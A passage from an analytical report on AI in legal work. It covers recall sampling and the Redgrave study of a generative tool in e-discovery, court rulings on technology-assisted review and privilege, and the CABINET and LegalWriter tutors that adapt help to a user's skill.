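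1. A lawyer who knows the case labels a random sample of the collection as responsive or not. The software never learns from this sample, so it can serve as a test later.
2. Reviewers label a second set of documents, and the software learns from those.
3. The software scores every other document for how likely it is to be responsive.
4. The lawyers compare the software's labels with their own on the test sample. If precision or recall is too low, reviewers label more documents and the software scores the collection again.
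5. Once the results are good enough, the lawyers draw a random sample from the documents the software rejected and count the responsive ones among them.

The employer in *Da Silva Moore* planned seven rounds of training, with at least 500 documents in each, and a final sample of 2,399 rejected documents.

A newer method, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that can start from a short query or a single relevant document. The software picks the documents most likely to be responsive, learns from the reviewer's decisions and picks again, so reviewers can stop when responsive documents become rare. Reviewers normally read every document before it goes to the other side.

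Generative tools skip the training. A lawyer tries out a prompt on some documents and then has the model label the whole collection.

### Counting omissions in a fixed collection

Lawyers can estimate how many relevant documents the software missed because the whole collection exists before the software runs. If they sample randomly from all of it, a missed document is as likely to turn up as one the software found. A supervisor can't check a drafted memo for missing cases this way, because no list exists of the cases it should have cited. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, points out that the software lawyers buy for document review often also writes summaries and chronologies, which have no answer key.

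The sample can be surprisingly small. The protocol in *Rio Tinto* gives this formula:

n = X² × N × P × (1 − P) / (M² × (N − 1) + X² × P × (1 − P))

Here n is the sample size, N the size of the collection, P the expected share of responsive documents and M the margin of error. X is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With a margin of two percentage points and P cautiously set at 0.5, a collection of one million documents needs a sample of 2,395, and a collection of three million needs 2,399.

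That margin applies to the share of the collection that is responsive, not to recall. An estimate of recall depends only on the responsive documents in the sample, and there may be very few. In the email collection researchers used for some early tests of technology-assisted review, a typical request matched about 0.6% of the documents. A sample of 1,000 would contain about six responsive documents, too few to distinguish a good review from a mediocre one.

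If the estimate is bad, the lawyers have to train the software further or lower the cutoff, and then test again.

### The Redgrave study

The opioid trial mentioned earlier is the most informative recent test of this kind. Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave LLP ran it and published the results in June 2026. They compared two ways of reviewing the same 45,004 documents. In the older workflow, active-learning software from the company Relativity selected documents for 24 junior lawyers, who decided which were responsive. In the newer one, a lawyer wrote prompts for Relativity's generative tool, aiR, which classified the documents as responsive or not.

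The task was harder than finding documents about opioids. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence that the company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal requirements. The expert who found the 73 responsive documents in the random sample of 1,000 hadn't seen the tool's answers.

| | Generative tool | Older workflow |
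|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| 95% confidence interval for recall | 77.9% to 94.2% | 52.3% to 75.3% |
| Documents selected from the sample | about 224 | about 120 |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for precision | 22.8% to 35.0% | 30.4% to 48.4% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Each document in the sample represents about 45 in the collection, so the generative tool missed roughly 400 responsive documents and the older workflow about 1,170. The two confidence intervals for recall don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

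Keeling also compares the workflows by elusion, the share of rejected documents that were responsive. The generative tool rejected about 776 of the 1,000 documents, including nine responsive ones, so its elusion was about 1%. The older workflow's elusion was 3%. Elusion is always low when responsive documents are rare, so both figures are less reassuring than they seem. A review that selected nothing would have had an elusion of only 7.3%.

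The study has strengths. Cameron, who criticises much of it, calls it serious work and notes that Keeling and colleagues counted close calls against the AI. Cimplifi, which supplied the junior lawyers, says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that they didn't know they were in a study. Keeling published *Results Are In* on Relativity's own blog, but concedes there that the generative tool was less precise and that one study can't serve as a benchmark for every case.

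### What the junior lawyers removed

Cormack and Grossman object that the headline comparison scored the two systems by different rules. In the older workflow, a document counted only if the software selected it and a junior lawyer then approved it. For the generative tool, every document it selected counted, because nobody reviewed its choices. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same rule to both, the gap disappeared or reversed.

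| Recall | Software's selection alone | After approval by the junior lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative tool | 87.7% | 59.5% |
| Older tool | 97.2% | 64.4% |

The study's headline compares the top left of this table with the bottom right.

The bottom row also shows that most of the older workflow's losses came from human review. Of the 73 responsive documents in the sample, the software missed about two and passed about 71 to the junior lawyers, who approved 47 and rejected about 24. If the same team had checked the generative tool's selection, they would have rejected about 20 of its 64 correct finds.

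The earlier example of residual error assumed that a reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the correct labels. Judged by the expert's labels, the junior lawyers made this mistake on about a third of the responsive documents they saw.

The junior lawyers also removed many non-responsive documents from the older tool's selection. The tool had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, or 76% of the collection. A random selection of that size would have reached 76% recall, so the tool's 97.2% is less impressive than it looks. Only about 9% of what the tool selected was responsive, and the junior lawyers raised that to 39%. Without them, the company would have had to hand over three quarters of its files. Cormack and Grossman say that using the older tool without the junior lawyers' review would probably cost too much to be proportionate.

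Their better evidence comes from comparing the methods at equal numbers of selected documents, where the remaining differences were within the margin of sampling error. They also trained their own method on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels. It selected documents without further human review and roughly matched the generative tool. At the junior team's average pace, 2,000 labels would take at least 50 hours. That is more than 18 hours but far less than 1,123, so most of the saving seems to come from no longer having people read every document rather than from the language model.

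The Redgrave paper has a reasonable defense. Law firms do use junior lawyers in this way, so a client choosing between the two services would want to know how each performs as a whole. The paper also states, and its critics agree, that the 64% reflects the reviewers, quality control and software together and isn't a property of the algorithm.

It is harder to defend Keeling's suggestion that the tool's broader selection is worth the extra documents it sends for human review. The tool selected about 10,000 documents, and reading them at the junior team's pace would take at least 250 hours. If the readers judged as the junior lawyers in the study did, recall would drop from 88% to about 60%. A client can get 88% recall in 18 hours only by handing over the tool's selection unread, and about 7,200 of those 10,000 documents would be ones the other side never asked for.

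### A quality check that reported 100%

The older workflow had passed its own quality check. The software sampled the documents it had set aside unread, found nothing responsive in the sample and reported a recall of 100%. That was nearly right for the software alone, which had lost only about two of the 73. But the check didn't cover the documents that the junior lawyers had read and rejected, which accounted for most of the losses.

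ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for a professional association of discovery specialists, shows how large this mistake can get. Its author, Douglas Forrest, has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, and plaintiffs are usually the side that wants stricter checks. The example is hypothetical:

| Group of documents | Size | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in group |
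|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and approved | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| **Total** | **5,000,000** | **3,000** | **690** | **605,000** |

A lawyer who samples only the unread documents assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. She divides the 250,000 approved documents by 250,000 + 80,000 and reports a recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

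Forrest's hypothetical reviewers are unusually bad, since 40% of the documents they rejected were responsive, but real gaps can still be large. Forrest cites a 2024 comparison, co-written by Grossman and Cormack, in which the narrower check gave 94% where the fuller one gave 65%, and 91% where the fuller one gave 55%.

The fuller check helps only if someone labels the sample correctly. Junior lawyers who misunderstood the request the first time will probably misunderstand it again. Forrest adds that reviewers may be biased if they know colleagues have already rejected every document in front of them. The Redgrave study avoided both problems by giving a mixed random sample to an expert.

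### When reviewers disagree about the right answer

Recall measures agreement with whoever labelled the sample. In the Redgrave sample the expert called 73 documents responsive, the junior lawyers approved about 120, and they agreed on 47. Researchers summarise this as overlap, the number of documents that both called responsive divided by the number that at least one of them did:

overlap = 47 / (73 + 120 − 47) = 0.322

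This is low but normal. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman collected, the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. When one expert labelled the same documents twice, the overlap between his two sets of labels was between 0.602 and 0.806.

Suppose two reviewers each select 100 documents and have an overlap of 0.35. Only 52 documents are in both sets, so if a court treats either reviewer's labels as correct, the other has a recall of 52%. An expert whose labels have an overlap of 0.602 with his own earlier ones would have a recall of about 75%. A perfect score may therefore be impossible for any tool or person, and a recall of 88% doesn't prove that exactly 12% of the responsive documents are missing.

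The generative tool also looks better when measured by overlap. When Cormack and Grossman counted only the documents it had graded "responsive" or "highly responsive", its overlap with the expert was 0.421, higher than the junior lawyers'. The tool may have applied the legal test better than they did, or the lawyer who wrote its prompts may have understood the request as the expert did. The study can't separate these explanations because it had only one expert and one set of prompts.

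In an older study that Peck quotes in *Da Silva Moore*, Grossman and Cormack attributed only 5% of disagreements to borderline documents and most of the rest to human error. In 2026 they write that disagreement doesn't make either review unreasonable. These claims are compatible, since a reasonable review may contain many mistakes. The opioid test probably left more room for honest disagreement than most requests, because people can read the same sales memo and differ on whether it shows reckless disregard of the law.

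After the blind review, Keeling and colleagues showed the expert the tool's reasons for selecting 151 documents that he had rejected. He then relabelled ten as responsive and, according to Cameron, moved six more to "borderline". If those ten corrections were right, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%.

Keeling presents this as the tool helping an expert catch what he had missed. Cameron replies that the tool's reasons may have persuaded him without being correct, and that no second expert judged whether they were. Nobody showed him arguments against the documents he had accepted. He also didn't recheck any documents without the tool's reasons, and experts who relabel documents change some of their answers anyway. His ten changes out of 151 are therefore weak evidence for either side, though they show that he didn't simply defer to the tool.

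### How courts came to accept imperfect recall

American courts ask whether a party's search for documents was reasonable and whether a better search would be worth its cost. The second consideration is called proportionality. Under this standard, a party that hands over two thirds of the documents it was asked for may have complied with the request.

The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* argued that the employer's lawyers had to certify their production as complete. Peck answered that they had misread the rule, which requires that certification only for the initial disclosures each side must make about its own evidence. A lawyer who signs a response to the other side's requests certifies a reasonable inquiry and a proportionate burden. Peck wrote that no lawyer could honestly certify completeness with three million emails, whatever the search method.

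Peck also compared the software with the alternatives, citing a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents about a train accident. They believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Peck concluded that the federal rules "do not require perfection". According to the law firm Littler, the district judge who upheld the ruling agreed that no review tool could guarantee perfection.

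The employer had proposed to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at a cost of $200,000. Despite the need for proportionality, Peck refused to approve a cutoff before anyone had seen what lay below it. He also declined to fix in advance how many relevant documents the final sample could contain, because their content matters more than their number. One highly relevant document among the rejects might require more training, while several that repeat known facts might not matter.

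By 2015 Peck considered it settled law that a party may choose to use such software. He said in *Rio Tinto* that courts shouldn't hold the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, since doing so would discourage lawyers from using it. The Redgrave result makes that comparison look sensible, because much of what the older workflow missed was lost in manual review.

Courts have been less consistent about who gets to see the evidence. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a lawsuit over insulin prices in which the parties disagreed about the stopping point, the validation process and the recall target. The defendant wanted to sample only unread documents. The judge was reluctant to impose the other side's method, but found that the defendant hadn't shown its own was reasonable and ordered samples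 from the full collection.

In June 2026 a magistrate judge in California took a more hands-off approach in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn used the same generative tool as the Redgrave study and let it make the final decision on each document, while people checked samples from each category. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role, though the plaintiffs never challenged it. The plaintiffs did ask for elusion estimates, but the judge refused. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that they first had to identify a specific deficiency in the documents they received.

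The plaintiffs are in an awkward position because only the party that holds the documents can measure elusion, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes. The opposing party has the strongest reason to look for omissions but can't see the rejected documents, and the producing party has little reason to check them apart from its lawyers' professional duties.

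The plaintiffs also failed to stop LinkedIn from narrowing the collection with 25 search strings before applying the tool. The tool's target collection held 204,444 documents, and sampling it cannot show what the search strings removed. Losses at successive stages compound. In an example from ACEDS, if search terms keep 50% of the responsive documents and software then finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%. The judge did not rule out a challenge to particular strings, and told the parties to discuss them.

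Other judges have ordered more disclosure. Two days after the *Schulte* order, another court in the same district made Uber hand over a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, 2026). On 10 July a federal judge in Washington sided with plaintiffs on transparency and validation (eDiscovery Today, *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items*, 2026). Parties can also settle such questions themselves. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the parties agreed on a protocol that treats generative AI as its own category of review (ACEDS, *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate*, 2026).

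### Privileged documents

The argument for expert checking depends on missed errors doing limited harm. This is often true for responsive documents, because a missed email may only repeat information found in twenty others. It is much less likely to be true for privileged documents, such as a client's confidential emails asking a lawyer for advice. A party may withhold these even if they are responsive. If the review misses one, the opposing lawyers can read what the client admitted or how the client plans to defend the case.

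Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an accidental disclosure doesn't forfeit the privilege if the party took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. But the parties may argue over whether the steps were reasonable, or whether that rule should govern at all, which was also disputed in the July case in Washington. Even if a court orders the email returned, the other side will still know what it learned from it.

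Sampling gives little protection against a single harmful document. Suppose a lawyer about to hand over 50,000 documents reads 1,000 at random and finds nothing privileged. At 95% confidence, as many as 0.3% of the documents, or 150, could still be privileged. If the set contains only one privileged document, her chance of finding it equals the share of the set she reads, so she would have to read 47,500 documents for a 95% chance.

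For this reason many lawyers still have people read documents one by one for privilege, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026). The article adds that older software has been less effective at this task than at finding responsive documents. It describes the use of a generative tool on about 500,000 documents in an antitrust case. A lawyer at the firm first spent nearly two weeks working out which people and firms were on the client's side, because copying in an outsider can destroy the privilege. The tool then sorted the documents into categories, including difficult ones such as emails to a lawyer that don't seem to ask for legal advice.

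The tool is set to flag too much, and people then check its calls, reading some categories more fully than others. This is sensible, since an unnecessary flag takes a few minutes to check and a missed document may expose a client's secrets. But the checker can wrongly remove a correct flag, just as the junior lawyers rejected responsive documents. If a tool flags 95% of 200 privileged documents and reviewers wrongly clear 5% of those, about 20 go to the other side, twice as many as the tool alone missed.

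Software could instead refer only the documents it is unsure about. Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) simulated this on 5,000 synthetic documents in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*. Referring 24% of them to a lawyer cut the share of privileged documents wrongly released from 8.3% to 3.2%, which was still eight times the 0.4% released when lawyers read everything.

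In the antitrust case, privilege review with the generative tool cost about 75% less than the estimate for reading every document. Arnold & Porter say the right amount of human review depends partly on how much risk of accidental disclosure the client will accept. They give no error rate for either method, so a client weighing that saving would have to guess at the risk.

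## Matching the assistance to the user's skill

Although the reviewers in the opioid trial were lawyers, they rejected about a third of the documents the expert wanted. A designer who relies on people to correct the software therefore has to know how skilled they are or adapt the software to each of them. CABINET adapts to each user. The learner's work is checked at the lower levels, and the user checks the classifier at the higher levels.

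### The five levels

Westermann and colleagues borrow their levels from a proficiency scale of the US National Institutes of Health, which runs from "fundamental awareness" to "expert".

| Level | Who finds the passages | Who labels them | Who checks | Most harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fundamental awareness | Legal experts, in advance | Legal experts | Nobody during use | A mistake in the example itself |
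| 2. Novice | Legal experts, in advance | Learner | Software, against the experts' labels | A mistake in the answer key |
| 3. Intermediate | Learner | Learner | Classifier, which can issue a warning | A warning about a correct label |
| 4. Advanced | User | Classifier | User | A wrong label that the user accepts |
| 5. Expert | User, helped by highlighting | Classifier | User | A passage that the software leaves plain and the user skips |

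Westermann and colleagues don't rank the errors. The last column depends on who could notice each one.

At level 1, the learner studies opinions that legal experts have already briefed, with explanations of their choices. This would require perhaps 10 to 20 carefully annotated cases, which Westermann and colleagues had not yet produced. A mistake in these examples is bad because the learner has nothing to compare it with and will take it as a model.

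At level 2, the experts have marked the important passages and the learner sorts them under headings. If her label differs from the experts', the software flags the difference and shows theirs. The feedback comes from the experts' answer key, not a classifier, so it is as good as the key. But the key has one answer per passage, and trained people often disagree about what is a rule and what is analysis, so she may sometimes lose a point for a defensible answer.

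The classifier first appears at level 3. The learner now chooses and labels passages in an unmarked opinion. The software warns her if a label looks very unlikely, but not if she overlooks a passage, though Westermann and colleagues expect selection mistakes to be most common among these users.

The largest change comes between levels 3 and 4. Through level 3, a classifier mistake gives the learner one misleading warning, but from level 4 on, it puts a wrong label in the brief unless the user corrects it.

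### Holding back a warning

Recognizing a wrong label is often easier than choosing the right one. In the earlier example of the unsigned contract, a probability of 0.55 for "reasoning" was a weak basis for proposing that label, but a probability of 0.08 for "facts" was a fairly good basis for doubting that one. A mediocre classifier can therefore be more useful for warnings than for proposals, if the software warns only in clear cases.

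Westermann and colleagues consider a false warning worse than a missed mistake at this stage. Suppose a student correctly files the court's ruling under "holding", sees a warning and moves it to "reasoning". Her brief is now wrong, and she will take a wrong idea of what a holding is to the next case. If she had made a mistake and received no warning, she would be no worse off than a student without the software. A practising lawyer would probably have dismissed the false warning.

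*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, a 2026 paper on a teaching assistant for mathematics, similarly recommends that feedback not sound authoritative when the system has no reason to be sure, and that the system admit when it can't judge a solution. It also considers the argument that a tutor's mistakes can be good for students, who learn to think critically by catching them. This may be true for some students, but only when they notice the mistakes.

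A designer could also change the wording of a warning instead of withholding it. *Evaluating an Intelligent Tutoring System for Making Legal Arguments with Hypotheticals* (Pinkwart, Ashley and colleagues, 2009) describes LARGO, in which law students diagram arguments made before the US Supreme Court. The justices test a lawyer's proposed rule with invented cases, and the student links each invented case to the rule it tests. If an invented case has no link, the student may have missed the connection, or the justices may have dropped the point. LARGO can't determine which, so it invites the student to think about it and never forces a change. It gives advice only when the student clicks a button.

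This approach is unobtrusive, but students have to click the button to get advice. In the first of two studies, paid volunteers asked for advice about ten times per transcript. In the second, a compulsory part of a course, students asked fewer than two times on average, and only 0.6 times by the last transcript. The second study found no overall benefit over a plain note-taking tool. Pinkwart and colleagues suspect that this is partly because students rarely asked for advice. The first study's results were more encouraging, but they came from small groups and may have been due to chance.

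The advice also helped little beyond the passages it covered. LARGO's hints covered 16 important passages, and the volunteers who used it marked all of them. They marked 32% of 17 other important passages that had no hints, compared with 26% for the students who only took notes.

### The warning experiment

To test CABINET's warnings, Westermann and colleagues used the same classifier and the same 1,440 sentences as in the labelling experiment. They paired every sentence with all six labels, as if six learners had each chosen a different one. This gave 8,640 pairs, of which 1,440 were correct and 7,200 were wrong. The software would warn about a pair if the classifier gave the label a probability below a set threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

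These are the results for 0.05:

| | Wrong label | Correct label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 5,952 | 122 | 6,074 |
| **No warning** | 1,248 | 1,318 | 2,566 |
| **Total** | 7,200 | 1,440 | 8,640 |

Westermann and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 2.0%, which is the share of warnings that were wrong (122 of 6,074). The term usually means the share of correct labels that drew a warning, which here is 8.5% (122 of 1,440).

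The difference matters because five in six labels were wrong by design, so a program that issued warnings at random would have been right 83% of the time.

The reported "false negative rate" of 48.6% has the same problem but errs in the other direction, making the software look much worse than it was. The figure is the share of labels without a warning that were wrong (1,248 of 2,566). The software warned about 82.7% of the wrong labels and missed 17.3%.

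### What a user would see

No real user gets five labels in six wrong. Westermann and colleagues don't calculate what would happen with a more plausible user, but their table contains the numbers needed to do it. If p is the share of labels that the user gets right on her own, then at a threshold of 0.05:

share of warnings that are false = p × 0.085 / (p × 0.085 + (1 − p) × 0.827)

| User's own accuracy | False warnings per 100 labels | Justified warnings per 100 labels | Share of warnings that are false | Mistakes without a warning, per 100 labels |
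|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (as in the experiment) | 1.4 | 68.9 | 2% | 14.4 |
| 70% | 5.9 | 24.8 | 19% | 5.2 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 8.3 | 48% | 1.7 |
| 97% | 8.2 | 2.5 | 77% | 0.5 |

A learner who labels 70% of sentences correctly would see about four warnings in a brief of 14 sentences, and 80% of such warnings would be justified. The warnings seem useful, especially if the software words them as a suggestion to look again. The absence of a warning would also be fairly informative, since only about 7% of the labels without one would be wrong, compared with 30% of all her labels.

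An expert who is right 97% of the time would still see three warnings every two briefs, but only about one justified warning every three briefs. The classifier is no worse than before, but the expert makes few mistakes for it to catch and many correct labels that it can wrongly flag. Warnings that help a learner are therefore mostly false alarms for an expert.

A higher threshold catches more mistakes but makes this worse:

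| Threshold | Wrong labels that draw a warning | Correct labels that draw a warning | False share at 70% accuracy | At 90% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82.7% | 8.5% | 19% | 48% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 87.3% | 11.7% | 24% | 55% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 91.0% | 17.8% | 31% | 64% | 86% |

Newer classifiers would do better, but they would have to improve a lot to serve the expert as well as the learner. For only one in five of her warnings to be false, as with the learner, the software could warn about only 0.6% of her correct labels, about a thirteenth of the rate in the experiment, while still catching as many mistakes. CABINET is therefore right to drop the warnings at level 4, though Westermann and colleagues don't give this reason.

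### Real mistakes are harder to spot

The calculation assumes, probably too optimistically, that the classifier can detect a learner's mistakes as easily as it detected the wrong labels in the experiment. The experiment gave equal weight to every wrong label, including absurd ones, such as calling a statement of the facts an "issue". Law students rarely make that mistake. They are more likely to confuse a holding with the reasoning behind it, and the classifier often confuses those too.

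Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested nearly the same method as CABINET's outside case briefs. They looked for mistakes in labelled data by ranking the labels from least to most probable according to a language model. This worked better than more elaborate methods, so Westermann and colleagues seem to have chosen a sensible technique.

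Chong and colleagues also compared different kinds of mistakes. In tweets where people had labelled each word's part of speech, they replaced 5% of the labels with either random labels or wrong labels that human annotators had chosen. The random mistakes stood out because the model gave them very low probabilities. The probabilities for the human mistakes overlapped much more with those for the correct labels, since people tend to go wrong where the text itself is confusing.

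If CABINET's classifier caught only half of a learner's real mistakes, 28% of its warnings would be false for a user who is right 70% of the time, 60% for one who is right 90% of the time, and 85% for one who is right 97% of the time. The figure of one half is a guess, because nobody has tested the classifier on labels that law students actually chose. Such a test would take little effort and would be more informative about level 3 than another set of random labels.

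Westermann and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that an isolated slip does little harm, while a student with a real misconception will repeat the mistake until the software catches it. If each mistake had an independent 17% chance of going unnoticed, the software would miss three in a row only about once in 200 times. The chances aren't independent, though, if the classifier tends to make the same mistake as the student. A student who regularly files holdings under "reasoning" may then get no warning about those mistakes, and may get one when she files a holding correctly.

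### Worked examples and unnecessary help

Level 1 is based on the well-established idea that beginners usually learn more from studying a worked example, a problem with its full solution, than from solving the problem themselves. Most of the evidence comes from subjects like mathematics and physics, where each problem has a clear solution.

The other half of the theory is the expertise reversal effect, in which a method that works better for beginners works worse for people who know more. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains the effect through working memory, which holds only a little at a time. Processing unhelpful material uses up capacity the task needs. An explanation of what a holding is can have this effect on someone who already knows how to brief a case.

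This supports CABINET's gradual withdrawal of help, but the best evidence from law supports it less clearly. In *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks*, Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues (2013) taught novice and advanced law students to reason about cases. Some students received worked examples, some a description of the steps to follow, some both and some neither. Worked examples beat unaided problem-solving for novices and advanced students alike, and the expertise reversal didn't appear.

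Westermann and colleagues cite this study as evidence that worked examples help, but it also suggests that CABINET may remove them too early. Nievelstein and colleagues had reasoned that loosely structured tasks take longer to master, so examples might stay useful for longer. But their advanced participants were still students, so the result doesn't show that a lawyer with ten years of practice would benefit.

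For level 2, designers have to decide how much to explain when a learner gets a label wrong. Explanations normally teach more than the bare answer. But *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an online experiment with novices, found no evidence that adding a personalised explanation to a generic one improved learning. It suggests that novices may gain as much from comparing their answer with the correct one, because they don't yet know enough to follow the explanation. CABINET's plan to show the experts' label may therefore be enough for a novice. At level 3, the classifier's warning doesn't include a reliable correct answer, so the learner has to work out the answer herself.

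### The LegalWriter trial

Without a test of CABINET on learners, the closest substitute is a trial of a German writing tool, reported in *LegalWriter* (Weber, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2024). German law students learn to answer legal problems in the appraisal style, a fixed order in which they raise a question, define the legal terms, apply the definitions to the facts and draw a conclusion.

LegalWriter classifies each sentence by its role in this scheme, highlights it in the student's text and points out gaps, such as a question without a conclusion. The student must still judge whether the conclusion answers the question.

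Weber and colleagues recruited students online and kept those who reported little familiarity with the appraisal style. In the final comparison, 32 students used LegalWriter and 30 used a version with a fixed checklist and general tips but no classifier. Everyone spent at least half an hour on the same case. A legal scholar from outside the project then graded the texts in random order on a scale from 1 to 5. The average grade was 3.41 with the classifier and 2.60 without it. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few students the true gain could be anywhere from about a quarter of a point to 1.4 points.

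The result challenges CABINET's caution. LegalWriter labels beginners' sentences throughout, whether or not a label is nearly certain to be right. About 31% of the sentences it marks as applying the law to the facts don't belong in that category, and its precision is 78% for legal claims and 62% for premises. The students still wrote better texts with it than without it.

The scholar's scale measured how completely a text used the appraisal style and how well its parts fitted together, which LegalWriter also displays. A student could therefore improve her grade by filling the gaps the tool showed her, even if her legal answer was wrong. The trial also didn't record how often students changed a correct sentence because of wrong feedback, and the average grade could have risen even if this happened often.

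Students rated the feedback's accuracy at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the general tips. One said the feedback gave "a sense of security", especially when it was positive. But beginners are poorly equipped to judge whether feedback is accurate, and they would feel just as secure if the tool had praised a mistake.

The trial can't show whether anyone learned the style, because no student wrote a second text without the tool. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a longer experiment in university courses, with three sessions using LegalWriter followed by one without it.

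### Estimating a user's level

All of this depends on assigning each user the right level, and Westermann and colleagues say they haven't addressed how to do that. The scale they borrowed describes how much help a person needs, which is information a supervisor might have but software doesn't.

Tutors built on large language models have the same difficulty, since a conversational tutor has to decide at every turn how much to help. Some of LegalWriter's developers went on to build CaseCoach, which guides students through legal problems in conversation. *Intelligent Tutoring for Law Courses* (Weber, Neshaei and colleagues, 2025) describes its design.

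*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 real conversations with chatbots that higher-education teachers had set up. The chatbots gave the answer away too early in 8.6% of the conversations and helped too much in 5.7%. In 57% of the conversations with an early answer, the chatbot hadn't first found out what the student knew. Liu and colleagues then added instructions aimed at other common failures and tested them with 200 college students. Excessive help fell from 17.5% to 0.8% of conversations, but early answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With only 100 students in each group, the rise may be due to chance, but it fits their conclusion that no single amount of help suits everyone.

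**Asking the user** to rate their own skill takes one question, and the LegalWriter trial screened participants this way. But people may misjudge themselves when it matters most. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, participants with higher self-rated familiarity were less accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong. The study concludes that they misjudged their familiarity. If CABINET relied on self-ratings, it would give the least supervised level to overconfident users who are bad at noticing its mistakes.

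A job title isn't a much better guide to skill. The Chartered College of Teaching notes that expertise, as the learning research uses the term, is narrow and specific to a task. A senior tax lawyer may not have briefed a case since her first year, while a second-year student may have briefed thirty last month.

**Test questions** measure what a user can do, but a short test measures it imprecisely. Pinkwart and colleagues gave the same argumentation test to first-year and third-year law students before any training. The averages were 0.58 and 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.11 in both groups. If the scores followed a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the averages would put about 41% of each group on the wrong side. Some of this overlap is real, because third-year students aren't all better than first-year students, but a designer couldn't safely assign levels with such a test.

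CABINET has a better test built in, because at level 2 it compares the learner's labels with the experts'. Suppose the software promotes anyone who gets at least 13 of the 14 sentences in one brief right. A learner with a true accuracy of 70% would pass only about 5% of the time, but one with 90% would fail 42% of the time. With three briefs and a pass mark of 35 out of 42, about 4% of the weaker learners would pass and 5% of the stronger ones would fail. (This treats all sentences as equally hard, which they aren't.)

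Three briefs are a reasonable amount of work, but they contain only about four holdings. A learner could pass comfortably by recognising facts and issues while still being very poor at identifying holdings, where the classifier's output will most need her checking. The software should therefore score each heading separately, but the 10 to 20 annotated cases planned for level 1 might be too few to do that reliably.

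**The history of corrections.** Once people use CABINET for real work, it could record how often they change a proposed label. This takes none of the user's time, but the number of changes is hard to interpret because nobody knows the correct labels at level 4. If 27% of the proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer changes 27% of them. A weak reviewer who corrects half of the mistakes and wrongly changes 18.5% of the correct labels also changes 27%, and her brief is no more accurate than if she had accepted every proposal.

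The number of warnings at level 3 is more informative, at least for large differences in skill. By the earlier calculation, a user who is right 70% of the time gets about 31 warnings per 100 labels, compared with 16 for a user at 90% and 11 for one at 97%. Users at 90% and 97% are hard to tell apart, and the method penalises a user for correctly disagreeing with the classifier. The software could solve this by occasionally including a passage that experts have already labelled and comparing the user's decision with the known answer.

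### When the level is too high

Suppose CABINET moves a learner to level 4 when she can label only 70% of sentences correctly by hand. At that level she reviews proposed labels, 27% of which are wrong. If she corrects half of the wrong labels and mistakenly changes a tenth of the correct ones, about 21% of the labels in her finished brief will be wrong, compared with 30% when she worked alone.

Her briefs have improved, so neither she nor her professor has an obvious reason to question the promotion. If the software measured her skill by the accuracy of her finished briefs, it would count the improvement as proof that she was ready. But she no longer gets warnings, and she gets less practice at deciding for herself. If she accepts enough wrong "holding" labels, she may learn to make the classifier's mistakes about what counts as a holding. No one would notice the problem until she had to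 brief a case without the tool.

At a law firm, the same promotion causes a different harm. A supervisor who believes an expert has checked the brief may not check it again, even though it still contains about three wrong labels.

Setting the level too low is less serious than setting it too high. An expert at level 3 has to label every sentence herself and dismiss about one false warning per brief. She may start dismissing justified warnings too, but she can still brief the case properly, and she will probably complain because the work is tiresome. A learner whose level is too high doesn't have that reason to complain. A designer could therefore let users move down whenever they like, but require them to score well on known answers before moving up, and occasionally remove the proposals for a brief to see how they manage without them.

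## How skill changes the benefit and the risk of AI help

CABINET places every user on a single scale that ends at "expert", but "expert" can mean at least three things: knowing the law, being good at the particular task, or knowing how the tool tends to fail. Someone with two of these can still miss errors because she lacks the third.

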